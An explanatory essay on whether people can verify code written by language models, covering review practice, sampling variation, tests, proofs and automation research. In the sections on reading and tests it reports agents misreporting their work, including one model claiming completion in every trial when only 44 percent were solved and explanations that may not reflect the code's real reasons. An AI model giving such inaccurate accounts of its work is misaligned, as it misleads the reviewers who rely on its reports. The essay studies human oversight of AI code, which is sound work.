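# Human Review of Code Written by Language Models: Can People Verify It, and Why Does Review Fail?

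## How code is reviewed, and what changes when a language model writes it

Code review is the examination of a proposed change to a program, by a person or a tool, before the program's owners accept it. Many software companies review code, as do many open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and offer to improve. The reviewer is usually a colleague of the author. The practice developed on the assumption, rarely stated because it was so obvious, that a person wrote the code, understood it while writing it, and would be available later to answer questions.

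Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have cast doubt on that assumption. A coding agent is a language model that reads a codebase, edits it, runs tools and submits the result with little human direction. On GitHub, the largest site where programmers store and share code, agents opened more than 40 percent of proposed changes in September 2026, up from 17 percent in March (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*). Google said in April that AI generated 75 percent of its new code, subject to approval by its engineers (EconoTimes, 2026, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*).

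Can the person who approves such code tell whether it is right? That depends a good deal on what approving involves.

### One small change, from submission to merge

Take an invented example. A public library runs a program that charges 20 cents a day for late books, and the lending desk asks for a three-day grace period. A programmer edits the program and opens a pull request (PR), which is a proposed change submitted for review with a description and a list of the altered lines. The list marks lines that go with a minus and lines that arrive with a plus:

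```
- fee = 0.20 * days_late
+ if days_late <= 3:
+     fee = 0
+ else:
+     fee = 0.20 * (days_late - 3)
```

The description reads "Add three-day grace period for late returns, as the lending desk asked." The results of the automated tests appear next to it. These tests are programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones. The author wrote two of these tests, and both pass. One checks that there is no fee for a book two days late, and the other checks that the fee for a book ten days late is $1.40.

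A colleague reads the change and leaves two comments. In the first, the colleague asks the author to give the number 3 a name, so that the next person to work on the program knows what it means and can change it in one place. In the second, the colleague asks whether someone who returns a book ten days late still gets the three free days. The author had assumed so, but the lending desk explains that the grace period is only for people who return a book within three days, and everyone else pays from the first day. The fee should therefore be $2.00. The code and the test contained the same error because the author wrote both with the same misunderstanding. The author corrects them and sends a new version, the reviewer approves it, and the author merges it (adds it to the shared code).

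Companies add checks and approvals to this loop but keep its basic form. At Google, according to its book chapter on code review, automatic checks run before any reviewer is notified and can send the change back to the author. Another engineer must then mark it "looks good to me", meaning that the code does what its author claims and others can understand it. An owner of that part of the codebase must agree that the change belongs there, and someone trained in the programming language must agree that it follows house style. Usually one person gives all three approvals. Google asks authors to keep changes to about 200 lines, expects a first response within 24 working hours, and considers a second reviewer rarely worthwhile.

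A reviewer's verdict is less binding than it sounds. GitHub's *About pull request reviews* lists three possible verdicts, which are comment, approve, and request changes. GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews* explains that a request for changes blocks a merge only if the project has set a rule that makes it do so, and that owners and administrators can merge a change nobody has approved. An old approval also remains valid after new edits unless the project has turned on a setting to prevent this. A change marked "reviewed" in a project's records may therefore have been read carefully for an hour or hardly read at all.

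### From formal inspection to a quick look

Code review once followed a much more demanding procedure. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) described a method that IBM had been using on its own projects. A good team had four people: a moderator, preferably from an unrelated project, and the program's designer, coder and tester. The full procedure had five steps. After an overview, which code inspections could skip, each member studied the material alone. Then the group met, and a reader, usually the coder, paraphrased the program aloud until the team had covered every piece of logic and followed every branch. The meeting was only for finding errors, and the moderator stopped any attempt to fix them there. The coder fixed the errors afterwards, and the moderator checked each fix. If the fixes changed more than five percent of the material, the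 team inspected all of it again.

Fagan planned for a slow pace of about 150 lines of code an hour, in sessions of no more than two hours, because teams found fewer errors after that. For systems programming, the whole cycle took about 90 to 100 person-hours.

In one case, a program of 4,439 statements at an insurance company, inspections of the design and the code found 82 percent of the errors. The program was small and written by two programmers, and the total includes only errors that somebody had found by the end of six months' use. In a systems-programming case the share was about two thirds. Fagan also required the specifications to be available at the inspection, a requirement that later practice mostly dropped. He defined an error as anything that made the program malfunction or kept it from its "expected or previously specified results", and reviewers need the specifications to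 check for departures from them.

Few teams could do all this, and it was poorly suited to software that changes every day. Kent Beck, in *Party of One for Code Review*, recalls that even when teams aspired to rigorous inspection, what they did was closer to asking a colleague to take a look before merging. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018), which drew on the logs of nine million reviewed changes at Google, describes lightweight, tool-assisted review as the norm in both industry and open source. So when people now call "human review" a safeguard, they almost always mean one person reading a list of changed lines and a description, and Fagan's 82 percent can't be used to judge how well that works.

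### What review is for

For *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird watched 17 developers at Microsoft review code, surveyed 873 programmers and 165 managers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject. The programmers' most common main reason for reviewing code was finding defects, which 44 percent ranked first. But only 14 percent of the comments concerned defects, mostly small logic errors such as a forgotten corner case, while 29 percent proposed tidier or more readable code.

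Comments are an imperfect measure, since authors ignore some of them and also fix things that nobody mentioned. Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues (2014), in *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects*, therefore compared the code that authors first submitted with the code that reviewers accepted. They looked at more than 30 open-source projects that claimed to review their code and found only two that reviewed every change: ConQAT, a tool for monitoring software quality, and GROMACS, which simulates the motion of molecules. They classified over 1,400 changes by hand. About three quarters concerned maintainability, meaning how easily people can read and alter the code later, and did not change the program's behaviour. About a quarter were functional. In the library's program, naming the number 3 was a maintainability change and correcting the fee was a functional one.

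Maintainability made up between 69 and 81 percent of the changes in every sample, even though the two projects differ in programming language, team and reviewing tool. Beller and colleagues counted every doubtful case as functional, so a quarter is more likely to overstate the share of functional changes than to understate it.

The 75:25 split means that a quarter of the repairs fixed functional faults. That figure is not a detection rate, the share of defective changes that a check catches, because nobody knows how many functional faults the submitted code contained. Reviewers could have produced the same split whether they caught every fault or one in ten.

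Several practitioners conclude that catching bugs is not the main purpose of code review. Google's chapter ranks it below making sure that other engineers can understand a change. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, sees review primarily as a way to keep the code base healthy. The programmer Glyph, in *What Is Code Review For?*, argues that review is not for catching bugs at all. Because people tire and overlook things, Glyph would leave that job to tests and other automatic tools, and have reviewers teach newcomers how the team works and pick up new ideas from them.

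This is largely right but overstated. The author's tests would not have caught the library's wrong fee, because they contained the same mistake as the code. A second person had to wonder what the lending desk had meant.

Review also makes both the author of a change and the colleague who approves it responsible for it. Managers told Bacchelli and Bird that nobody should be able to alter the code "secretly", and Google keeps each review on file so that engineers can later look up why code was added.

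### What a reviewer learns from knowing the author

Reviewers reasonably decide how closely to read code partly by judging its author. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, identify three signals from earlier research on human authors: the author's track record, familiarity with the subsystem (the part of the program that the change touches), and responsiveness to questions during review. These signals all weaken when a model writes the code, but for different reasons.

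Reviewers use a colleague's track record to judge how much to worry and where to look. In Glyph's example, a reviewer might check a late-career colleague's code for habits left over from older languages, and an early-career colleague's code for gaps in the tests. Both colleagues will learn from comments, so the reviewer can gradually worry less about mistakes they have stopped making. Glyph argues that a language model's errors, by contrast, are spread more evenly across the range from beginners' slips to experts' oversights, and that the model does not learn from comments on one change before it writes the next.

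The second half of that argument is open to dispute. Teams write their corrections into instruction files that the agent reads before each task. Glyph thinks this does not work and probably never will, but the technology changes every few months, so that forecast may be too confident. Still, a reviewer cannot take the learning for granted, because even when a team knows an agent's habits well, the vendor may replace the underlying model.

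Familiarity with the subsystem matters because programs are full of constraints that nobody wrote down. If someone who has looked after the library's billing code for six years changes it, the reviewer can presume that they know about the yearly audit that reads the same figures. An agent knows what it has found in the files and in its instructions. The person who gave the instructions may know the subsystem thoroughly or may never have opened it, and the altered lines look the same either way. (In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, fewer reviewers counted such familiarity as a reason for trust when the code came from a model.)

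Understanding a change is the hardest part of reviewing it, according to the developers whom Bacchelli and Bird interviewed, and in 20 to 40 percent of cases reviewers went to talk to the author in person. When an agent wrote the code, the person who submitted it may be unable to answer the reviewer's questions. The agent will produce an explanation, but the reviewer has to check that too, and it may not be a true account of why the code looks as it does. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) lists a lack of "author stewardship" among the burdens that developers at a large software company reported. The problem continues after the review. The engineer Addy Osmani asks how the engineer on call will debug the code at two in the morning if its author cannot explain why it works.

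Open source maintainers have always had this problem, since they review the work of strangers. Beck thinks this made the case for review stronger, because maintainers did not know the contributors and could not trust them not to break the system. But a stranger who sends a good change, answers questions about it and returns with another becomes someone the maintainers know. Strangers also had to spend time writing the code, which limited how much they could send.

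Automatic tools also wrote code changes before language models did. Google has long used them to make the same change in many places at once, and it asks reviewers to be less strict with these changes because other engineers have already reviewed the process that generates them. This works for a tool that applies one known transformation. But a language model writes each change from scratch, so approving its earlier changes does not amount to approving the process that produces the next one.

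According to Google's chapter, authors take extra care and read through their own work before sending it because they know it will be reviewed. An agent's user can skip that read-through, in which case the reviewer may be the first human to read the change.

### Three situations that look alike

People use "checking AI code" to mean at least three different activities, and evidence about one does not automatically apply to the others.

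A language model may suggest a few lines of code while a programmer is working. The programmer, who knows what should come next, keeps or rejects them. Rahman and colleagues call this AI assistance, as opposed to AI authorship, because a human remains in control of the work.

A person may also review code written by their own agent. They know what they asked for, which is a great advantage, and they can ask again if the result is disappointing. But they did not choose the method, the change may span dozens of files, and they may be very eager to finish.

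A pull request is hardest to review when someone else's agent wrote it. The reviewer neither requested the code nor wrote it, and knows its intention only from a description that the agent may also have written. If the person who submits the pull request has not checked the code, the reviewer has to do all the checking. The developer Simon Willison puts filing pull requests with code you have not reviewed yourself at the top of a list of bad habits in working with agents. Osmani reports that the maintainers of the programming language OCaml rejected a 13,000-line AI-generated pull request because no one had the capacity to review it, not necessarily because the code was bad. At Fagan's rate of 150 lines an hour, a team would have needed about 87 hours of meetings to review it.

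In practice, reviewers can seldom tell which lines a model wrote, so they guess from the description of the change, the tests and the submitter's behaviour.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Whatever the situation, the code is right or wrong and the reviewer accepts or rejects it, which makes four outcomes:

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Code is right** | Correct approval | Under-reliance, if distrust of the source or appearance led to the rejection |
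| **Code is wrong** | Over-reliance, if trust in the source or appearance led to the approval | Correct rejection |

Over-reliance means accepting wrong output because one trusted its source or appearance, and under-reliance means rejecting correct output because one distrusted them. A reviewer who checks a change line by line and still misses a subtle fault has made an error but has not over-relied. A maintainer who rejects flawless code because the product does not need it has made no error. Researchers can count outcomes to measure how often reviewers go wrong, but to learn why, they have to vary something, such as the label that names the author, and see whether the verdicts change.

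A study needs to report both rows to show whether reviewers can tell right changes from wrong ones. Suppose that 90 of 100 pull requests are right and 10 are wrong. A reviewer who approves everything gives the correct verdict 90 times but has a detection rate of zero. A reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect detection rate but also rejects 90 good changes.

Judging whether code is right also requires a standard. The library's first version matched the author's reading of the request but not the lending desk's. Until somebody wrote a specification, a statement of what the program is supposed to do, a reviewer could not have told from the five altered lines which row that version belonged in.

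## What reading, testing and proof can establish about a generated program

Suppose the lending desk has now written its rule down. There is no fine for a book returned up to three days late, but after that the fine is 20 cents for every day late, including the first three. Can a reviewer find out whether a program follows this rule?

A language model may write two different programs when given the same request twice. This randomness doesn't imply that there is nothing stable to verify, though people who doubt that generated programs can be verified often start from it.

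### How a model samples a program

A language model writes in tokens, which are words, pieces of words, or symbols such as `<=`. For each new token, the model uses the request and the text written so far to score every token it could add. Software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to them. A short function takes a few hundred draws.

Suppose the model has written `if days_late` and, to use invented numbers, the next token is `<=` with probability 80 percent, `<` with 15 percent and `>` with 5 percent. In four runs out of five the line becomes `if days_late <= 3`, and a book three days late is free. In about one run in seven the model writes `<` instead, a difference of one character, and the borrower of that book pays 60 cents.

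A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. The software divides every score by the temperature T before it computes the probabilities:

```
P(token i) = exp(score_i / T) / sum over all tokens j of exp(score_j / T)
```

If the invented probabilities are for T = 1, the chance of `<=` rises to 96 percent at T = 0.5 and falls to 59 percent at T = 2. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the highest-scoring token each time.

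A model that always picks the highest-scoring token often produces different programs from the same prompt, although many researchers have assumed that it doesn't. Computers round after each step of a sum, so the order of the additions can change the last digits. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A company that serves a model processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change how the chips split up their sums. A token's score may therefore shift very slightly depending on how many other requests are in the batch. This usually makes no difference, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one the model picks, and that choice affects everything the model writes afterwards. Operators can remove this source of variation by fixing the order of the sums,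 which usually makes the model slower.

Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*, measured how much the generated programs vary when the model is given the same problem repeatedly. They sent 829 programming problems from three collections to GPT-3.5, one of the models behind ChatGPT at the time, five times each, and ran all five programs on the same tests. At temperature 1, no test produced the same output from all five programs for 76 percent of the problems in the hardest collection and 48 percent in the easiest. At temperature zero, the shares fell to 44 and 18 percent. For 40 percent of the problems in the easiest collection at temperature 1, one of the five programs passed every test and another passed none.

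These figures are not a reliable guide to the agents of 2026, because GPT-3.5 got most of the hard problems wrong, and a program can be wrong in many more ways than it can be right. Correct programs give the same results on every valid test, however differently they are written, so a better model's programs vary less in behavior even if their text varies as much as before. Lowering the temperature made GPT-3.5 more consistent but hardly more correct, and that finding is more likely to last. On the hard problems, the average program passed 15 percent of its tests at temperature 0 and 16 percent at temperature 1.

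Agents add another source of variation because they work in many rounds, each starting from the results of the last. *No Need to Lift a Finger Anymore* (2023), another early study of ChatGPT, suggested setting the temperature to zero to reduce variation in programs that ChatGPT wrote in a single round, but programs it repaired over several rounds could still vary at that setting. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives "one run is one draw" as the first rule for evaluating current agents.

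*Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) followed the development of a 21,000-line program for analysing Apple software. Claude wrote the whole program, including its tests, over several weeks. In 14.3 percent of the events in which Claude generated code, the code contained an error that the tests caught before Claude saved it to the project's history. This figure comes from one project and one family of models, and it excludes errors that the tests missed. It is still fair to assume, for an example, that a model is right nine times in ten, though that may be generous.

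### A random author and a fixed text

Generating a program can involve chance, but the finished program is a file whose contents are fixed. The fee program, for example, contains either `<=` or `<`, and that symbol stays the same each time someone opens the file. A reviewer can therefore read the program, run it and reason about it exactly as if a colleague had written it.

The same code can behave differently from one run to the next, and this was true long before language models. Some programs do several things at once, with a result that depends on which finishes first. If two clerks add fees of $2 and $1 to the same $5 account at the same moment, both copies of the program may read $5. One then writes back $7 and the other $6, so one fee is lost. Programs also depend on outside things such as the clock, a database or another company's servers. The reviewer therefore has to consider every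 order of events and every input that could occur, which is harder than checking one run, although the code under review is still fixed.

Programs that call a language model while they run are a newer exception. If the library's program sends borrowers' excuses to a model and waives the fee when the model rates them as convincing, a reviewer cannot tell from the code which excuses will succeed. But the reviewer can treat the model's answer as an input that might be anything and check the code around it, for example to see whether the program could ever waive more than the borrower owes.

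A reviewer's approval covers only the text they checked, so it lapses when somebody generates the code again. Jarmak applies this strictly to automatic checks. A verdict holds for one version of the code, one version of the checking tool and one environment, and a corrected program gets a new identity and needs a new verdict. Git, the version control system GitHub uses, labels each version with an identifier computed from its contents, so a team can easily confirm that the text it merges is the text somebody approved. By default, GitHub keeps an old approval valid after new edits, which is risky because the approval didn't cover them. The risk is greater with an agent, which may rewrite the whole file in response to a comment about one line.

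Suppose that each program the model writes for the library's request is correct with probability 0.9, independently of the others. A reviewer checks one thoroughly and finds it correct. If the library installs that program in all twenty of its branches, all twenty charge the right fees. If each branch instead asks the model for its own program, the chance that all twenty are correct is 0.9^20, or about 0.12, and on average two branches will charge the wrong fees. Checking the first program doesn't change the probability that each new one is correct, which is still 0.9.

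In practice nobody knows that the figure is 0.9, so a correct program is weak evidence about the model that wrote it. As a statistical rule of thumb, after n successes and no failures, one can be about 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. A team would therefore have to check 300 programs and find no errors before it could claim a failure rate below one percent, and it would have to start again whenever the vendor replaced the model. Even if the failure rate were exactly one percent, there would be about an 18 percent chance that at least one of the next twenty programs was faulty.

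### The comparison with compilers

A popular argument against reviewing generated programs is that nobody reads what a compiler produces either. A compiler translates the code people write into instructions for the processor, and programmers review the code they wrote, not the translation. On this view, the request to the model is the new source code, and people can stop reading the generated program.

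It is mostly true that compilers are deterministic and language models are not. This is the usual objection, but it is the less important difference between them. A model that always returned the same program for the same request would still return a wrong program every time if that program used the wrong meaning of "grace period".

Unlike a language model, a compiler has a precise definition of its input. The standard for the programming language C defines the meaning of nearly every statement, deliberately leaving some cases open, so the translation of almost any C program is either faithful or not. Compiler developers can test against that definition. For the C compiler CompCert, researchers also wrote a machine-checked proof that the translation preserves the program's meaning. The request "Add three-day grace period for late returns" has no such definition, and somebody at the lending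 desk had to choose between two reasonable readings of it.

Compilers contain errors, but one compiler translates an enormous number of programs, so an error in it tends to affect many people, one of them reports it, and the repair benefits all the compiler's users. Far fewer people can notice an error in a program that a model wrote for one library, and repairing it helps nobody else.

People can leave generated code unread if something else checks it well enough. That would have to be tests or proofs, which have an advantage over human readers because a computer can easily rerun them on every new version. A person who has to approve a regenerated program must read it again from the start.

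### Reading

In 1953, the logician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem about properties of what a program does, as opposed to how its text looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property. Some people take Rice's theorem to show that nobody can verify programs at all.

No algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether it computes a library's late fees correctly. Suppose one could. Take any program P and write a new program that runs P, discards the result, and then computes the late fee correctly. The new program charges the right fees if P finishes, but never charges anything, and so isn't correct, if P runs forever. Checking the new program would therefore show whether P finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

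The theorem rules out a single method that works on all programs, but it still allows a correct verdict on the program under review, or on most programs that anyone would want to merge. A checker can also avoid this limit by sometimes answering "don't know", and human reviewers can do the same by sending back code they can't follow. The theorem applies equally to programs written by people, and it isn't considered a reason to stop reviewing those.

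Some programs are easy to verify by reading. Here is the library's corrected version:

```
if days_late <= 3:
    fee = 0
else:
    fee = 0.20 * days_late
```

The first branch charges nothing if the book is at most three days late, and the second charges 20 cents for every day if it is later than that. A reader who checks these two cases has covered every possible number of days, which no list of tests could do. Readers can also notice what the code leaves out. They might ask what happens if a faulty date makes `days_late` negative (the first branch charges nothing), or whether the fee should ever stop growing.

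Reading gets harder quickly as programs grow. Ten independent yes-or-no decisions in a row create 1,024 possible paths through the code. The changed lines also depend on code that the reviewer isn't looking at. For example, a reviewer can't tell from the name `days_late` whether it includes days when the library was closed, because that is determined in another file. Reviewers also have trouble staying alert.

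Reviewers deal with this by relying on explanations, which increasingly come from the agent. Leith also checked the factual claims that Claude made to its user during the project, using language models for much of the checking. Claude's answers were 94.3 percent accurate when it reported or verified a fact, but only 79.4 percent accurate when it proposed a fix to the design. Roughly one response in every four or five contained at least one inaccuracy. Explanations of that quality help reviewers find their way around unfamiliar code, but a reviewer who approves a change because the explanation made sense has at best verified the explanation. An agent's statement that it has finished is even weaker evidence that the code works. In one set of 1,750 agent runs that Jarmak describes, one model submitted work in every trial, and an external check found the task solved in 44 percent of them.

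### Tests

A test shows what a program does on one input. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, about 18 billion billion, and a computer running a billion tests a second would need nearly 600 years to try them all. Whether testing finds a bug therefore depends on which inputs the tester picks.

In the library example, the tests use books that are two and ten days late. Neither test would catch a program that uses `<` where it should use `<=`, because the two versions differ only for a book exactly three days late. An experienced tester would try three and four days, on either side of the point where the rule changes. A program could even pass both tests without computing anything, by storing the two expected answers and returning them.

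Testing a program on inputs picked at random from real use gives evidence of how often it fails. If the program charges the right fee on 300 randomly chosen past returns, the library can be fairly confident, by the same rule of thumb, that it gets fewer than one return in a hundred wrong. That may well be good enough for late fees, but it isn't enough where an attacker can choose the input, since the attacker will look for the one case in a billion that fails.

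Tests can catch errors even when the model that wrote the code also wrote the tests. Claude wrote all 1,467 tests in Leith's project, and they caught the errors in those 14.3 percent of code-generation events. A model that makes a slip in the code may well not repeat it in the tests, because working out the expected answer for one example is a separate task from writing code for all cases. But a misunderstanding of the request affects both the code and the expected answers, as it did with the library's $1.40 fee. The easiest remedy is to get a few expected answers from someone who knows what the program is for. If the lending desk had written "ten days late, $2.00", the first run would have failed.

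Even good tests cover only part of what a project's owners want before they merge a change. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark called FrontierCode that also measures the rest. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source developers turned work from projects they maintain into tasks for coding agents, spending over 40 hours on each, and defined what "mergeable" means in their own project. The grading combines tests with a weighted list of criteria, and a solution that fails any criterion marked as blocking scores zero. The score is averaged over five attempts, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, which covers an intermediate version of the benchmark.

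Cognition reports that its benchmark has an 81 percent lower rate of false positives (bad solutions that the grading accepts) than SWE-Bench Pro, an established benchmark that grades with tests. Cognition made this comparison itself, and the relative figure does not show how many bad solutions either benchmark accepts.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, released in October 2026, gives more weight to unstated requirements. For example, a request might describe a bug in one part of the code when the same bug also exists in a neighbouring part, and a thorough programmer would fix both. Other criteria cover whether the agent reuses what the project already has, follows its conventions and writes tests that would catch errors. Claude Opus 5.5 came first at release with 45.5 percent, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 42.8 percent and Grok 4.7 with 28.6 percent.

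Each score is an average of partial marks, in which a solution that fails any blocking criterion gets zero and no solution can get more than full marks. A score of 45.5 percent therefore means that at least 45.5 percent of the attempts met every blocking criterion, and possibly many more did. The tasks are also hard by design, so they don't represent everyday work. For both reasons, the scores don't show that more than half of AI code is unfit to merge.

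The benchmark also suggests that human review misses errors. Its tasks come from real projects, which had already accepted a solution to each. When Cognition audited those solutions, it frequently found subtle cases that they handled badly. The benchmark's reference solution now differs from the project's own in 80 percent of the tasks, though some of the differences may not be repairs. In one project, an auditing agent found a security hole in code that the maintainers had merged, and Cognition reported it to them.

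### Proof

A computer can sometimes check all of a program's possible inputs at once instead of trying them one at a time. An SMT solver takes a logical formula and either finds values that make it true or shows that no such values exist, though on hard formulas it may do neither. To check a program, one writes a formula that is true when an input makes the program fail in a particular way. Any values the solver finds are a failing input, and showing that there are none proves that the program never fails in that way.

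In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) used a solver called Z3 to find failing inputs in 3,500 programs that seven models had written in response to 500 security-sensitive requests. One recurring line of C reserves memory for a list of n whole numbers, at four bytes each, by computing n times 4. This is correct in ordinary arithmetic, but if the computer keeps only 32 bits of the result, the product wraps around to 4 when n = 2^30 + 1. The program then reserves room for a single number and tries to store more than a billion, overwriting whatever lies next to it in memory. The solver produced concrete failing values for 1,055 flaws. On a smaller set of programs with 90 such flaws, six standard code-checking tools together found only two.

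Blain and Noiseux founded the company that makes the checking tool, and they left out the most capable models of the time. There is also a more interesting problem. Their published formula for this flaw assumes 32-bit arithmetic. On most current computers C would do this multiplication in 64 bits, and there a positive 32-bit n cannot make it wrap around. The solver's answer to the formula is correct either way. Whether it is an answer about the program depends on whether the formula describes the machine that the program will run on. (They did get six of seven selected flaws, of several kinds, to cause failures in small test programs that they built for the purpose.)

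Every proof about software has this feature. The computer checks that the program matches a formal statement of what it should do, under stated assumptions, and people have to judge whether the statement and the assumptions are the right ones. The library's program shows how much can slip through. This version works in whole cents, because computers store 0.20 only approximately:

```
def late_fee(days):
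    if days <= 3:
        return 0
    return 20 * (days - 3)
```

Suppose that the specification has three clauses, which must hold for every whole number of days from zero upwards:

1. The fee is never negative.
2. The fee is zero if the book is at most three days late.
3. Returning a book later never makes it cheaper.

The proof is easy. For three days or fewer, the function returns 0, which satisfies the second clause and isn't negative. For more than three days, `days - 3` is at least 1, so the fee is at least 20 cents. The third clause requires comparing an earlier return with a later one. If both fall within three days, both are free. If only the earlier one does, it is free and the later one has a fee. If neither does, the later return has the larger `days - 3` and costs more. A proof checker would correctly accept this proof.

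But this program contains the original misunderstanding. It charges $1.40 for a book ten days late, when under the lending desk's rule the charge should be $2.00. Each of the three clauses is true of that rule, and someone reading them might well approve them, but they are incomplete, since even a function that always returns 0 satisfies them.

The missing clause is that a book more than three days late costs 20 cents times the number of days late. With that clause added, the proof fails, and a solver can produce a counterexample at four days, where the function charges 20 cents but the rule requires 80. The specification is now complete, but it nearly repeats the program, so reading the code would have served a reviewer just as well.

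Proof saves a reviewer work when the specification is much shorter than the program. Sorting is the standard example. A fast sorting routine can be long and intricate, but its specification is only that the output is in order and contains exactly the same items as the input. Without the second condition, a routine that always returns an empty list would pass. A reviewer can check that short specification and leave the routine to the proof checker. It doesn't matter whether a person or a model wrote the proof, or whether anyone can follow it, because the checker checks every step.

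For a long time the obstacle was the enormous amount of work such proofs took experts, but that is changing fast. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company's newest models took 30 hours during testing to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means writing it in a form a computer can check. The theorem is well suited to this because its statement fits on one line and mathematicians have agreed for centuries about what it means. A library's rules about late books are mathematically trivial by comparison, but somebody has to find out what they are before writing the specification. If an agent writes the specification along with the program and the proof, it can build the same misreading of the rules into the specification and the program, and the proof will still succeed.

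Some of what maintainers care about is hard to express in formal logic, such as whether a change follows the project's conventions or whether the next programmer will be able to understand it. But where a complete specification exists, people can approve the specification instead of the code. If a model then rewrites the program and the new version passes the checker, the approval still holds for everything the specification covers. An ordinary pull request comes with a description and some tests rather than a complete specification, so somebody still has to read the code.

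## Why people miss errors in work that is usually right

Programmers who change an unfamiliar program have to understand it first, or the change won't work. In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, the software engineering researcher Diomidis Spinellis (2026) describes this as a control gate built into programming. A person who approves an agent's change can skip this check. Once the automated tests succeed, a reviewer who has misread the code can approve it as easily as one who has understood it, and may not learn of the mistake until something breaks.

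Reviewers therefore have to judge their own understanding, which people tend to do badly. Spinellis cites the illusion of explanatory depth. When psychologists asked people to explain devices such as sewing machines, can openers and photocopiers, they found that people understood them much less well than they thought. The gap was wider for explanations than for facts, procedures or stories, and reviewers need explanations. Someone may know every symbol in `20 * (days - 3)` and still be unable to say why the program subtracts 3, the question that would have exposed the library's wrong fee.

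Reviewers of human-written code never had to pass the gate either, but the author usually had. When an agent writes the change, nobody may have passed it.

Spinellis also argues that a model's errors are harder to spot than a person's, because a model produces plausible text whether or not it is correct. This may be true, but the essay contains no measurements of code reviewers. Another explanation is that tests remove the obvious errors, so the ones that remain look plausible whether a person or a model wrote the code.

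Fagan's inspections required somebody to paraphrase the program aloud in front of the team. A modern reviewer could do something similar by writing down what the change does and when it would fail. Research on vigilance, much of it about cockpits and control rooms, gives little reason to think that people can follow Spinellis's closing advice to be more vigilant just by trying.

### Watching a machine do the work

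In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about computers taking over from human operators in chemical plants and similar industries. Engineers automated a plant because the computer did the job better than the operator, and then asked the operator to watch the computer and take over if it failed. Bainbridge thought the operator's new job was close to impossible.

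One reason is that attention declines when people watch for rare events. In the best-known of the experiments that Norman Mackworth published in 1950, people watched a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed about one in six in the first half hour and one in four in the second, after which the rate hardly rose. Bainbridge cited Mackworth's experiments when writing that even highly motivated people cannot watch a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. That claim is stronger than his results, because people still caught most of the double jumps after the first half hour.

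Loss of knowledge is a bigger problem. People remember what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by controlling it and seeing what happens. Operators who only watch lose that knowledge, and Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of the time still depended on skills their operators had gained by running them by hand. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Those who ran plants manually would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing.

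Plant managers tried to make operators pay attention by having them keep a log, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. People can also tick through an approval checklist without paying attention.

A pull request, unlike a chemical plant, doesn't change while someone reviews it. Bainbridge's operators could not check a computer's decisions as fast as it made them, but a code reviewer can spend an afternoon on five lines. Bainbridge concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't short of time. So the half-hour limit applies poorly to code review, but the argument about knowledge still applies well. A programmer comes to understand the surrounding code while writing a change, whereas a reviewer who opens the same change between two meetings starts without that understanding and may not make the effort to gain it.

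Bainbridge's five-page paper argues from other people's studies and reports no new experiment. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* revisited the argument three decades later with case studies from three fields, and concluded that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. This is encouraging for the theory, although researchers who choose case studies to look for ironies are likely to find some.

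### Trusting the right things

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) described three ways people use automation badly. Misuse is relying on automation too much, so that people fail to monitor it or let it bias their decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. In code review, these correspond roughly to over-reliance and under-reliance. Abuse is when designers and managers automate whatever they can without considering how people will perform, leaving people with whatever tasks remain. A company that has agents write its code and assigns approval to whoever is available fits this description fairly well.

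According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms are a common reason people ignore or underuse automated tools, and they often occur because designers don't account for how rare the target problem is. For example, if 10 of 1,000 code changes are defective, a checker that flags 90 percent of defective changes and 10 percent of sound ones raises 9 correct alarms and 99 false ones. Programmers who find that eleven in twelve alarms are false will soon stop reading them and miss the nine correct ones.

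*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automatic, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is what the person does, and it doesn't depend only on trust. A reviewer who thoroughly distrusts an agent can still approve its change because the week is ending and forty more changes are waiting.

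Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. But a reviewer whose trust is right on average may still trust some changes too much and others too little. Suppose an agent gets 98 percent of changes to on-screen text right but only 70 percent of changes to billing. A reviewer who spends two minutes on every change has what Lee and See call poor resolution, because the reviewer's trust barely varies with large differences in the agent's ability. Lee and See also want trust to be specific to the function the system is performing and to reflect its ability at the time, which may change when a vendor replaces an agent's model.

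In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 64.9 percent of the 239 practitioners reported less initial trust in AI-authored changes than in human-authored ones. It's hard to say whether this lower trust is well calibrated without knowing how good the changes were. Being a little suspicious of every change also doesn't show a reviewer which one to worry about.

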